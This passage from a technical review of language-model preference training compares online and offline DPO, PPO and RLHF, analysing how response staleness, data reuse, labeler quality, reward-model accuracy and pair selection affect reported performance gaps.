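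For instruction following, the listed settings, including a fixed reference model, matched at every value of $s$. The gap was still much larger, at 30 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 with this judge, though its size depends on the judge. Refreshing the responses every 10 updates ($s=10$) recovered all but 1.5 of those points. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, this recovered only 4.8 of 12.2 points, while refreshing every 5 updates recovered nearly all of them. There is only weak evidence that ten updates make responses stale, because the $s=10$ run came within two points of the online run in the other three combinations of benchmark and judge.

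At $s=100$, the instruction-following runs became too unstable to use. They had a $\beta$ of 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the mathematics runs, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy drift further with each update. A response that is 99 updates old may come from a very different policy. The number of updates is therefore a poor measure of age when comparing experiments, and the KL divergence between generator and policy would probably be a better one.

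The offline run may also have reused the same responses many times. At a batch size of 32, one pass over 1,000 prompts takes about 32 updates, so the full 1,500 updates make about 47 passes. The policy that the team evaluated may have had fewer, because they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts. If they sampled the offline responses only once, the offline run could have trained on each pair up to 47 times, while the online run drew up to 48,000 new pairs. The gap could then be due to overfitting to the 1,000 pairs rather than to the age of the responses.

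The team's pipeline may instead have kept sampling from the frozen starting model. In their mathematics experiments, they tracked the entropy of the offline run's samples throughout training, and they note that those samples did not come from the current policy. If the pipeline did keep sampling from the frozen model, only the prompts repeated. The run would still be offline in effect, because the frozen model could have generated all the responses in advance. Nobody can make the same calculation for mathematics, because the number of updates is not public.

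*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* compared online and offline training on summarization, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a single reward model as labeler. The online arm trained for five rounds, with new samples and labels in each, while the offline arm made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the online policy gained substantially, whereas the offline policy levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. From the second pass onwards, every offline pair was both old and already used in training. An arm that drew new pairs from the starting model for each pass would separate the effect of age from that of reuse.

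The same paper found a smaller gap on general chat, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback prompts. Three online rounds of DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 32.0% to 45.4%, and three offline passes raised it to 41.3%. One online round raised it to 39.8%. If the offline passes used that round's samples, as in the summarization experiment, training on them repeatedly still helped a little.

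Sun and colleagues used the same starting model, source of prompts and benchmark, but trained their offline policy on other models' responses. After two rounds, the policy trained on its own samples scored 44.5 and the offline policy scored 27.8. The gap had grown from 4 points to 17. This comparison is only rough, because the two papers used different labelers and numbers of rounds and reported different scores for the untrained model. It still suggests that the choice of offline data can matter more than the move from offline to online training.

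### Static responses and the starting model

UltraFeedback contains four responses to each prompt, written by various language models and scored by GPT-4. Its standard pairs match the highest-scoring response with one of the other three at random. Sun and colleagues used these pairs as their static data and built on-policy pairs by sampling two responses from the current policy. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, then labelled both sets, but GPT-4's scores had already helped determine which responses were in the static set. Every static pair therefore includes the highest-scoring of four candidates, an advantage that the on-policy pairs lack.

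Training ran for two rounds of one epoch each. Each round used either static or on-policy data, and all four combinations were tested. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the average answer length in characters.

| Data in each round | Llama-3 win rate | Llama-3 length | Zephyr win rate | Zephyr length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 1,924 | 8.1 | 824 |
| Static | 27.7 | 1,605 | 20.8 | 1,903 |
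| Own | 34.0 | 2,014 | 13.7 | 1,278 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 1,723 | 23.8 | 1,757 |
| Static, then own | 40.6 | 2,094 | 33.3 | 2,575 |
| Own, then static | 36.4 | 2,010 | 22.2 | 1,656 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 2,473 | 19.2 | 1,746 |

Llama-3 gained more from its own samples than from static data in every comparison, but Zephyr did so only after a first round on static data. After a first round on its own samples, Zephyr still gained more from static data (8.5 points versus 5.5).

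Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had preference training before the experiment, whereas Zephyr had only had supervised fine-tuning. The team also fine-tuned Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B in the same way as Zephyr. All three did better with static data in every comparison, though many of the differences were below two points. A paper that tests only an instruction-tuned Llama model may therefore find an advantage for on-policy data that would not appear with a less trained model.

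How far off-policy the static responses were doesn't explain why the models differed. Sun and colleagues paired static responses with on-policy ones and checked which was more probable under the policy. The on-policy response was more probable in 91% of pairs for Llama-3, 89% for Zephyr and 87% for Phi-2. By this rough measure, the static data were about equally off-policy for all three models, yet only Llama-3 gained more from its own samples at the start.

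In the team's two-stage account, a model first needs diverse examples ("preference injection") and later benefits most from high-quality data ("preference fine-tuning"). To tell which stage a model is in, they had PairRM compare its samples with the static responses on 2,000 prompts. They place a model in the second stage if its samples win more than half of the comparisons. Llama-3's samples won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a round of training on static data, Zephyr's share rose to 66%.

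This test picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases across the five models. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples, when its responses won 58% of comparisons but it still gained more from static data. The test measures only which set of responses the labeler prefers, so its success supports the simpler rule of training on the better responses at least as well as it supports the idea of two stages that require different data.

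Whether the rule holds also depends on the loss. With SLiC-HF, another method that learns from preference pairs, a static round took Llama-3 to a win rate of 28.9, and the model's own samples then won 66% of the comparisons. The win rate fell to 12.7 after training on those samples, although by the rule they should have helped.

### Longer answers as a rival explanation

Zephyr's answers were very short at first, averaging 824 characters. A round of training on static data more than doubled that average, while a round on its own samples raised it by about half. When Zephyr trained on its own samples after the static round, the average rose again, to 2,575 characters. The data that lengthened the answers most also raised the win rate most.

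The pattern holds beyond these two comparisons. There are three comparisons between static and on-policy data for each of Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2, one from the starting model and one after each kind of first round. In eight of the nine, the policy with the longer answers had the higher win rate, even though the benchmark corrects for length. The exception is again Zephyr after a round on its own samples, when static data gave slightly shorter answers and a higher win rate. Phi-2's answers differed in length by less than 100 characters in every comparison, so its three cases add little evidence.

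Length can't be the whole explanation, because a longer answer may be a better one. In one of the team's examples, the model has to supply a word to complete the sentence "She was wearing a ____ dress." Untrained Zephyr answers "Red". After a static round and a round on its own samples, it offers ten suggestions, most with a sample sentence. Such an expansion might add useful detail to an answer about history, but here the short answer was already complete.

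The correction can also reverse a result. Static training made Llama-3's answers shorter, and its uncorrected win rate fell from 24.5 to 22.9, but its corrected rate rose by 3.1 points. So whether static data helped Llama-3 depends on how well the correction works.

The two-stage account can be extended to include length. Two samples from untrained Zephyr are probably both short, so a preference between them gives little information about longer answers. Static pairs come from several models and can pair a long answer with a short one. Once Zephyr has learnt to write at length, its own samples can provide that contrast too. The lengths of the responses in the training pairs would help to check this, but Sun and colleagues did not report them.

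### Separating origin from quality

Sun and colleagues ran a better test using a third source of responses. They sampled pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labeled them with PairRM, and trained Zephyr on them with the same prompts. These responses were off-policy for Zephyr but high-quality. On 805 prompts, GPT-4 preferred a random Llama-3 response to the higher-ranked static response about 59% of the time, after correction for length.

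In the first round, Zephyr gained 5.4 points from the Llama-3 pairs, almost exactly what it gained from its own samples and less than half of what it gained from static data. In both the Llama-3 pairs and Zephyr's own pairs, one model wrote both responses. Quality and origin don't explain the gains, since the Llama-3 responses were better than the static ones and came from a different model than Zephyr's own. The team found that the difference in log probability between the winner and loser of each pair stayed close to zero during training for the Llama-3 and Zephyr pairs but varied widely for the static pairs. They call this property diversity, but it is closer to contrast within a pair than to variety across the dataset.

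After a static round, the order changed. Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own samples, 8.6 from the Llama-3 pairs and 3.0 from static data. The static pairs were apparently the ones it had just trained on, so repetition probably explains part of why they helped so little. The Llama-3 pairs, which were new but came from another model, closed more than half of the gap between the static pairs and Zephyr's own samples. Without the correction for length, they closed all of it, with a win rate of 37.0 against 36.9 for Zephyr's own samples. This leaves little firm evidence that Zephyr needed responses from its own distribution in particular.

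*CroCo* swapped EuroLLM's own pairs for a smaller model's and drew the opposite conclusion, that origin matters, not quality. Its main recipe samples 64 responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. The winner is the response with the highest score, and the loser is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average.

Training EuroLLM on responses from the smaller model, aya-3B, changed more than the origin of the data. The reward model gave aya-3B lower average scores in every language, so its responses were weaker by the labeler's own standard. The team also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM at 0.7. A lower temperature makes the choice of each token less random, so 64 responses at 0.1 are likely to be much more alike, which leaves less contrast between winner and loser. Training aya-3B on EuroLLM's responses would have shown the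 effect of higher-quality data from another model, but the team tested the swap in only one direction.

The difference is also small. When each language had its own training run, EuroLLM's own pairs raised its benchmark scores by an average of 0.7 points over seven languages, and aya-3B's pairs raised them by 0.1. Excluding Italian removes the difference, leaving both sets of pairs with an average gain of 0.2 points. When all the languages shared one training run, the gains were 0.4 points with EuroLLM's pairs and 0.2 with aya-3B's.

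*CroCo* also compares online and offline timing in one experiment, in which the offline arm did better. On Danish tasks, offline DPO on EuroLLM's own samples improved scores by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and held that level. Online DPO, with the same reward model, stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The team attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases. But to save compute, they sampled only 16 responses per prompt in the online arm, against 64 in the offline one, so the online pairs probably had weaker winners and less contrast. They describe the result as suggestive.

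### How coverage improves over rounds

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* offers a theory of when repeated sampling should help. It compares the sampling policy with the target policy, which best balances the true reward against the KL penalty. Each response is described by a list of numerical features, and the policy's parameters are the weights on these features. Coverage is the smallest number $C$ such that, in every direction in feature space, the variance of the target's responses is at most $C$ times the variance of the sampled responses. When $C=1$, the samples vary at least as much as the target's responses in every direction. A value of $C=400$ means that in some direction the samples have only 1/400 of the target's variance, so labels on them carry little information about that direction.

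Suppose that after $k$ rounds the policy's parameters lie within a distance $r_k$ of the target's, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$. If the next round has $n$ newly labelled pairs, then with high probability the theory gives

$$r_{k+1}^2\le\frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $A$ collects constants and a logarithmic factor. A policy closer to the target covers it better, and better coverage makes the next batch of labels more informative. The process can therefore speed up as it goes.

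The main condition is that each batch must exceed a threshold proportional to $C(R)$, where $R$ bounds the distance at the start. For example, suppose $A=1$, $R=3$ and $C(r)=e^{2r}$, which is the paper's general upper bound. Coverage at the start is then about 403. With 400 pairs per round, the bound on the distance falls from 3 to 1.00, then 0.14, then 0.06, after 1,200 pairs in total. With 40 pairs per round, the bound after the first round is 3.2, which is no better than the initial 3, so the guarantee never applies.

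An offline learner that samples only from the starting model keeps that model's coverage throughout training. In the worst case, its error falls no faster than $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$. In the same illustration, it would need about 123,000 pairs to come within 0.06 of the target. Poor coverage therefore increases the number of pairs offline training needs for every gain in precision, while it affects online training mainly in the early rounds.

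The proof assumes that the labels follow the true preferences, that preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, and that the policy class contains the target. If a reward model provides the labels, the first assumption fails and the policy converges to the reward model's preferences instead. The limit on offline learning is a worst case based on a deliberately difficult starting model, so it doesn't predict how large the gap will be in any particular experiment.

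The theory allows for another model's responses to be a better starting point than a model's own samples. If another model wrote the offline responses, that model's coverage replaces the starting model's in the offline bound. A model that writes only short answers may cover a target with long ones very poorly, and a mixture of other models may cover it better. The static round may have moved Zephyr close enough to the target for its own samples to become informative. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Sun and colleagues did not measure coverage.

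The theory fits the results from Meta more directly. The theory's algorithm is semi-online, since it completes a DPO fit on a whole batch before it samples again. It requires a large enough batch in each round, but the theory gives no reason to refresh the generator after every update. Lanchantin and colleagues likewise gained nothing on mathematics by refreshing at every update instead of every hundred.

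## The quality of the labels and the reward model

The labels in an offline dataset come from whichever people or language model its makers used at the time. An online run needs a labeler that can answer at every training step, so developers use a reward model or a large language model. That labeler is often newer or larger than the source of the offline labels, or trained on more comparisons. The online arm may therefore have better labels as well as fresher responses.

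Labels can change the outcome even when the pool of responses stays the same. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, and chose the preference pairs in two ways. When they ranked responses by GPT-4's single overall rating, the model averaged 60.3 on their benchmarks. When they ranked them by the average of GPT-4's ratings of separate aspects of quality, it averaged 61.0. They also built three subsets of 10,000 prompts, with responses from strong, middling and weak models. Training on these subsets gave scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively, so the strength of the models that wrote the responses made little difference.

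### A two-by-two comparison

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed dataset with its original labels and a new, stronger labeler. It can train on fixed or fresh responses, with either labeler, which gives four possible runs. These invented figures are win rates against a common baseline:

| | Original labeler | New labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | 50% | 56% |
| Fresh responses | 52% | 64% |

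Using the new labeler on the fixed responses adds 6 points, while using fresh responses with the original labeler adds only 2. Making both changes adds 14 points. A typical paper reports only the 50% for offline training with the original labeler and the 64% for online training with the new one, and attributes the gap to sampling.

To fill in the top right cell, the laboratory relabels each stored pair with the new labeler, swapping the preferred and rejected responses wherever it disagrees with the old label, and then retrains the offline arm. The gap falls from 14 points to 8. The laboratory can use the DPO loss in all four cells.

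The two separate gains add up to 8 of the original 14 points. The other 6 are an interaction, a gain that appears only when the laboratory makes both changes. One possible cause is that the original labeler is unreliable on the policy's newer responses, so fresh samples help little until a better labeler ranks them. Sampling adds 2 points with the original labeler and 8 with the new one. Both figures are correct, so researchers should state which one they report.

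The bottom left cell is usually the hardest to fill. If people wrote the original labels, researchers would have to bring them back to judge new responses throughout training. Fitting a reward model to their old labels is cheaper, but the new labels then come from a model that only approximates the original labelers' judgments.

Some studies change both the source of the responses and the labeler in one step, then change only the source in the next. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares three DPO runs that start from the same model. The first run uses an existing preference dataset. The second replaces each preferred response with the one that a reward model scores highest among several samples from the starting model, which changes both the source and the labeler. The third keeps the reward model but draws the samples from the policy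 that the second run produced. Responses improved at each step, but only the last step isolates the effect of sampling from a newer policy.

An offline arm can also have a modern labeler from the start. *OffSeeker* (2026), a study of research agents, sampled several attempts at each task from a fine-tuned model, had a strong language model score them, and ran offline DPO on about 21,000 of the resulting pairs. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used one reward model to score both a policy's own responses and those of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. With the labeler fixed, a lightly trained Mistral model did better with the larger model's responses, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it did better with their own.

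### Human labels against PaLM 2-L

The main comparison by Guo and colleagues changes both the responses and the labeller, without testing either change alone. Offline DPO trains on stored responses with human labels, while online DPO trains on fresh responses labelled by PaLM 2-L. Human raters preferred online DPO's summaries in 64% of comparisons and offline DPO's in 8%, with ties in the rest. On a five-point quality scale, the online policy averaged 3.95 and the offline one 3.46. The gaps were larger for helpfulness (4.08 against 3.44) and harmlessness (4.41 against 3.57).

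This result depended heavily on the labeler. The team repeated online DPO on summarization with two smaller versions of PaLM 2, S and XS, as labelers. According to the judge, Gemini Pro, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time with the large labeler, but only 47% with S and 36% with XS. Human raters also scored the offline policy above the online policy trained with XS, but only slightly (3.46 to 3.41).

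Fresh sampling may still have helped in these experiments. The XS labels may have been much worse than the human ones, in which case fresh responses could have made up for most of the difference. On the helpfulness task, where the policy was the S model, online DPO won 59% of comparisons with offline DPO even when XS was the labeler, and 89% with the large labeler. An offline run on the stored pairs, relabelled by PaLM 2-L, would have separated the effect of fresh sampling from that of label quality.

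Guo and colleagues also compared online DPO with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's preferences scores the policy's responses. They argue that both methods had feedback of the same quality, so only the learning procedure differed, but another of their experiments contradicts this. When online DPO used that reward model as its labeler, it won less than 30% of comparisons with online DPO labelled directly by PaLM 2-L. The reward model evidently lost much of the information in PaLM 2-L's judgements. Online DPO still beat reinforcement learning when both used the reward model, which is the fairer comparison of the two procedures.

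*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), a study of models that handle both images and text, likewise found that online DPO gave more consistent gains with a 34-billion-parameter labeler than with a 7-billion-parameter one.

### DPO and PPO on identical preference data

Ivison and colleagues removed one source of unequal labels by training PPO's reward model on exactly the pairs that DPO learned from. The policy and the reward model both started from Tulu 2 13B. PPO led DPO by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points across five datasets, but the lead ranged from 0.1 points on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to 1.2 on UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena.

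PPO's average advantage over DPO also combines gains on some skills with losses on others. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and behind by 2.5 on truthfulness. Only the coding gain appeared on every dataset. The safety gain came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO made the model much less safe and PPO reduced safety less. On truthfulness, PPO scored lower than DPO on four datasets, including by 8 points on Nectar, but 2.2 points higher on UltraFeedback. The loss in truthfulness therefore depends on the preference data.

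The team then varied the reward model, training versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of preference datasets more than four times as large. To test each one, they used it to pick the best of 16 responses from the untrained policy, and then to run PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. DPO on UltraFeedback had scored 61.0.

| Reward model | Gain from best of 16 | Average after PPO | Lead over DPO | Grade-school mathematics after PPO |
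|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 62.2 | 1.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 7.3 | 61.6 | 0.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 10.3 | 62.8 | 1.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 9.5 | 61.8 | 0.8 | 51.5 |

Every alternative to the 13B UltraFeedback reward model was better at picking responses, but only the 70B UltraFeedback model produced a better policy on average, mostly because the policy improved at mathematics. Even so, PPO's lead ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 points depending on the reward model, and that 1.2-point difference is larger than the average lead of 0.7. The 70B runs also used a weaker KL penalty, which the team had found to suit larger reward models, so size was not the only change.

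### More accurate reward models and better policies

Later work has also found only a loose link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO with 17 reward models of varying accuracy, starting each time from Tulu 3 8B SFT. That model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Weak reward models led to weaker policies. Above a modest level of accuracy, the policies' scores levelled off near the DPO score, though the best of them beat it.

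This plateau held only when the reward model matched the policy. When Malik and colleagues built the reward model from Llama Instruct instead of a Tulu model, performance dropped sharply, even when the reward model ranked near the top of their benchmark. A weaker KL penalty did not remove the drop. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also lowered performance. A newer reward model with a higher benchmark score can therefore put the online arm at a disadvantage.

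A reward model's size is an equally unreliable guide to its quality. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) ran PPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reward models and tested the resulting policies on 20 benchmarks. The paper's own 7-billion-parameter reward model, pretrained to tell apart the outputs of different policies, raised the average score by 9.0% over the starting model. The policy trained with it was 6.7% better than one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. A paper comparing PPO with offline DPO could report a large or a small online gain, depending on which of the two reward models it used.

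Accuracy is not enough, partly because the spread of a reward model's scores also matters. Suppose two reward models rank a policy's two responses correctly, but one scores them 0.50 and 0.51 and the other scores them 0 and 2. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy according to differences in score, so the first model provides a much weaker signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and found that a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little did worse than less accurate ones. For a couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model even worked better than the true reward. Standard online DPO uses only the ranking, so the same reward model might work well for DPO but badly for PPO.

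### When a misspecified model favours RLHF or DPO

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse when errors in the reward model should matter. They use "RLHF" for the two-stage method that first fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it. A class of models is misspecified if no setting of its weights can represent the target. For reward models the target is the true reward, and for policies it is the best policy under the KL-penalized objective. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, their results are:

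| Reward class | Policy class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the true reward | Contains the best policy | RLHF and DPO are both optimal |
| Contains the true reward | Misspecified | RLHF is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better |
| Misspecified | Contains the best policy | DPO is optimal, and RLHF may fall short |
| Misspecified | Misspecified | Either can win |

When the policy class is misspecified, it doesn't contain the optimal policy. RLHF with access to the true reward still finds the policy in the class with the highest value. DPO finds the policy whose log ratios best predict the preferences in the data, which may not have the highest value. Online DPO can't always close this gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to the true one. When the reward class is misspecified, RLHF passes the reward model's errors on to the policy. DPO avoids these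 errors because it fits the preferences directly.

In the special case of the last row where the two classes can express exactly the same preferences, RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both. But the theory assumes that online DPO gets labels drawn from the true preferences on every fresh response, whereas RLHF's reward model learns only from labels on the reference model's responses. Online DPO's advantage here comes from fresh responses and true labels together, and it may not hold when a learned reward model supplies the labels.

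Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with the true reward and a weak policy. Online DPO did better with the weak reward model, whether or not the policy was weak. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model also explains why DPO beat PPO, the online method, in one of the original DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues.

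Limited data add another difference. Suppose that only $k$ of the $d$ features describing a response affect its reward. A reward model can exploit this simplicity. A DPO policy, by contrast, has to choose each token with the value of all possible continuations in mind, and this value depends on the reference model as well as the reward, so the simple structure disappears. In a two-token example, Shi and colleagues prove that, with $n$ labelled pairs, the squared errors in the estimated reward scale as

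$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}.$$

With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, the reward model would need about a third as many pairs as DPO. Achieving this faster rate requires searching for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical. The guarantee for a practical alternative is too loose to prove an advantage at the sample sizes where DPO's lower limit applies. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, though, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than a DPO policy when data were scarce.

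### The best and worst of N samples

The online and offline arms of a comparison can share a labeler but use it differently. The standard recipe for online DPO in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs the highest-scoring of several responses with the lowest, whereas a stored dataset often has only two responses per prompt.

If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, the expected gap between the best and worst of $N$ samples is

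$$2N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the share of the distribution below $z$. The last column below converts each gap into a Bradley-Terry preference probability, treating one standard deviation as one point of reward.

| Samples per prompt | Expected gap in standard deviations | Probability that the better response wins at that gap |
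|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 76% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 91% |
| 25 | 3.93 | 98% |
| 200 | 5.49 | 99.6% |

Swamy and colleagues drew 25 responses per prompt in their online arm, so the reward gap within its pairs should have been about 3.5 times the gap between two random samples. A larger gap gives a clearer training signal regardless of when the policy generated the responses. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that DPO converges faster on pairs with a large reward gap, provided that the policy also assigns a much higher probability to the response with the higher reward.

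More contrast between paired responses does not always produce a better policy. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from four starting models, scored them with one reward model and trained on the best and worst. Performance did not improve steadily with larger samples, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse. These pairs gave the lowest training loss, which the team saw as a possible sign of overfitting. Extreme scores are also more likely to contain large scoring errors. If quality and error contribute equally to the variance of normally distributed scores, error makes up half of the expected gap between the selected responses, so it grows as the contrast does.

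Xiao and colleagues then took 200 samples per prompt and tried every pairing of seven points in the score distribution. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a response two standard deviations above the average score with one two standard deviations below it gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Pairing responses two and one standard deviations above the average gave only 34.6%. The generator, labeler and loss were the same in each case, so pair selection alone changed the win rate by more than 13 points.

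All of these runs were offline, because the samples came from the starting model before training. Best-and-worst selection is therefore no reason to prefer online training, and a fair offline arm can draw the same number of samples once and apply the same rule. Guo and colleagues instead avoided this confound by drawing only two responses per prompt in their online arm. Where human labels are expensive, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) offers a method for choosing which pairs from a fixed pool to send for labelling.

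### Answer checkers and new information

A learned reward model is unreliable on responses unlike its training data, and calling it again doesn't help. An answer checker compares the final answer with a known correct one, so it is as reliable on responses from late in training as on those from the start. In that sense, the checker gives the online arm new information by supplying true labels for previously unlabelled responses.

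*Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) limits its online training to about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about images, because a program can check the answers without an unreliable reward model or costly human verification. However, the resulting labels only show whether the final answer is correct. A policy that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and the checker will then reward whatever reasoning came with the guess.

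Relabelling still helps when a checker is available, because the laboratory can run it on the stored responses and make the offline labels as accurate as the online ones. But it can't add correct answers that the dataset lacks. Suppose the starting model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. Eight stored samples will include a correct answer less than 1% of the time, and without one the labels can't favour a correct answer. If training on easier problems raises the policy's success rate on the hard problem to one in four, eight fresh samples will include a correct answer 90% of the time. The online arm can then learn from a problem that was useless to the offline arm. This gain comes from sampling, so a fair comparison should preserve it.

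The number of true labels can still differ between the arms. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) studies learning from a fixed preference dataset and then from noisy observations of the true reward. It calls a comparison with purely offline DPO unfair and builds a version of DPO that also receives online rewards. When an answer checker supplies the labels, the equivalent is to give both arms the same number of checked responses and sample all of the offline arm's responses from the starting model.

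## Reward models trained on the same preferences as the offline policy

A stronger online labeler can easily explain a performance gap between online and offline methods. The gap is harder to explain when the reward model is trained on exactly the same preference pairs as the offline policy, because its labels for new responses contain no human judgement beyond what is already in those pairs. Swamy and colleagues explain the difficulty with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory that processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any. By this argument, training a reward model and using it to label new responses should at best match training the policy directly on the original pairs.

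### When both routes lead to the same policy

They also prove an equivalence, defining a policy's reward for a response as the log probability it assigns to that response, $r_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The theorem assumes that the available reward models and policies can express exactly the same set of rewards, and that optimization is exact. The simplest version replaces the reference model with a bonus for entropy, $H(\pi)$, which is larger when the policy spreads probability over more responses. The argument has four steps.

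1. The direct route picks the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximizes the sum of $\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$ over the preference pairs.
2. The two-stage route first picks the reward model $\hat r$ that maximizes the same sum with $r(x,y)$ in place of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Both searches maximize the same quantity over the same set of functions, so $\hat r(x,y)=\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$.
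3. The second stage then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy. Substituting $\log\hat\pi$ for $\hat r$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]+H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

4. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, so the best choice is $\hat\pi$, which the direct route had already found.

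With a reference model, the log ratio replaces the log probability, and the proof also requires the policy class to contain the best solutions to the losses with and without the reference. Shi and colleagues' proof of a tie for matching classes doesn't need that condition, but it assumes unlimited data.

Swamy and colleagues' theorem holds for any number of preference pairs and any coverage, but for simplicity they assume a single best solution in the proof. A real dataset leaves out most possible responses, so many reward functions can fit it equally well. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that training a policy and training a reward model have the same set of solutions. The two may still reach different solutions in that set, which may then differ on responses missing from the dataset.

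Fresh samples can contribute little without informative labels. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), for example, treats a human demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own sample as the rejected one. With a linear loss, its average update is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning, because pushing down all of the model's own samples by the same amount has no effect on average.

### The summarization experiment

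Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 human-written summaries. From each resulting SFT checkpoint, they trained an offline DPO policy and a reward model, each with one pass over the same 92,900 preference pairs. The reward model used the same network as the policy, with an added linear layer that outputs a score.

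For the other arm, they sampled 25 summaries of each post at a temperature of 0.1, ranked them with the reward model and paired the best with the worst. They then ran DPO on these pairs with the same hyperparameters and number of gradient steps as the offline run. Each experiment used three seeds, and GPT-4o judged the summaries of 600 posts.

The arm with the reward model won more often than offline DPO, which the team had put considerable effort into tuning. The lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points when the team trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data. A check that didn't use the judge also favored the arm with the reward model.

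The paper calls this arm online DPO, but to save computation, the team sampled all the responses in one batch before the first update. This makes it offline training on the starting model's own samples. The 10 to 12 points therefore reflect changes in the source of the responses, the labeler and the selection of pairs, but not in timing.

A second version is closer to online training. It samples new pairs once from the finished offline DPO policy, then continues training that policy on them. The resulting policy did better than both the original offline policy and a second offline pass with the same number of steps. However, this run also changed the reference model from the SFT model to the offline DPO policy.

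### Redundant samples and unfamiliar responses

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels for these samples come from a reward model fitted to the old preference pairs, and that one could compute the best policy from that model without sampling, by working backwards from complete responses. This computation is possible only in principle, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens there are around $10^{249}$ possible summaries of 53 tokens, the longest the experiment allowed. The data processing inequality limits how much information can reach the policy, but not how much computation the policy needs to use it, and sampling could reduce that computation.

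The team also considered this possibility and compared it to a Sudoku puzzle, which gets easier with more squares filled in, even if the original squares already determine the solution. To test it, they sampled responses to the prompts from the supervised dataset, labelled them with the same reward model and added them to the training data. This more than doubled the training set but barely changed the win rate. The result counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because 92,900 labelled pairs may already have provided most of the benefit that redundant samples can give.

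Reward models may also generalize better than policies to unfamiliar responses. One experiment compared three scorers built from the same network and preference pairs: the reward model, a policy trained without a reference model, and the DPO policy. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the reward model predicted preferences best and the DPO policy worst. Each scorer was then used to choose the best of $N$ fresh samples, and as $N$ grew, the quality of the chosen summaries followed the same order. The reward model therefore had an advantage on familiar responses as well as new ones, and both advantages need an explanation.

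Choosing among the DPO policy's samples by the policy's own log ratios raised the win rate, although the separate reward model ranked the samples much better. But in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, policies judged pairs of their own samples no better than chance.

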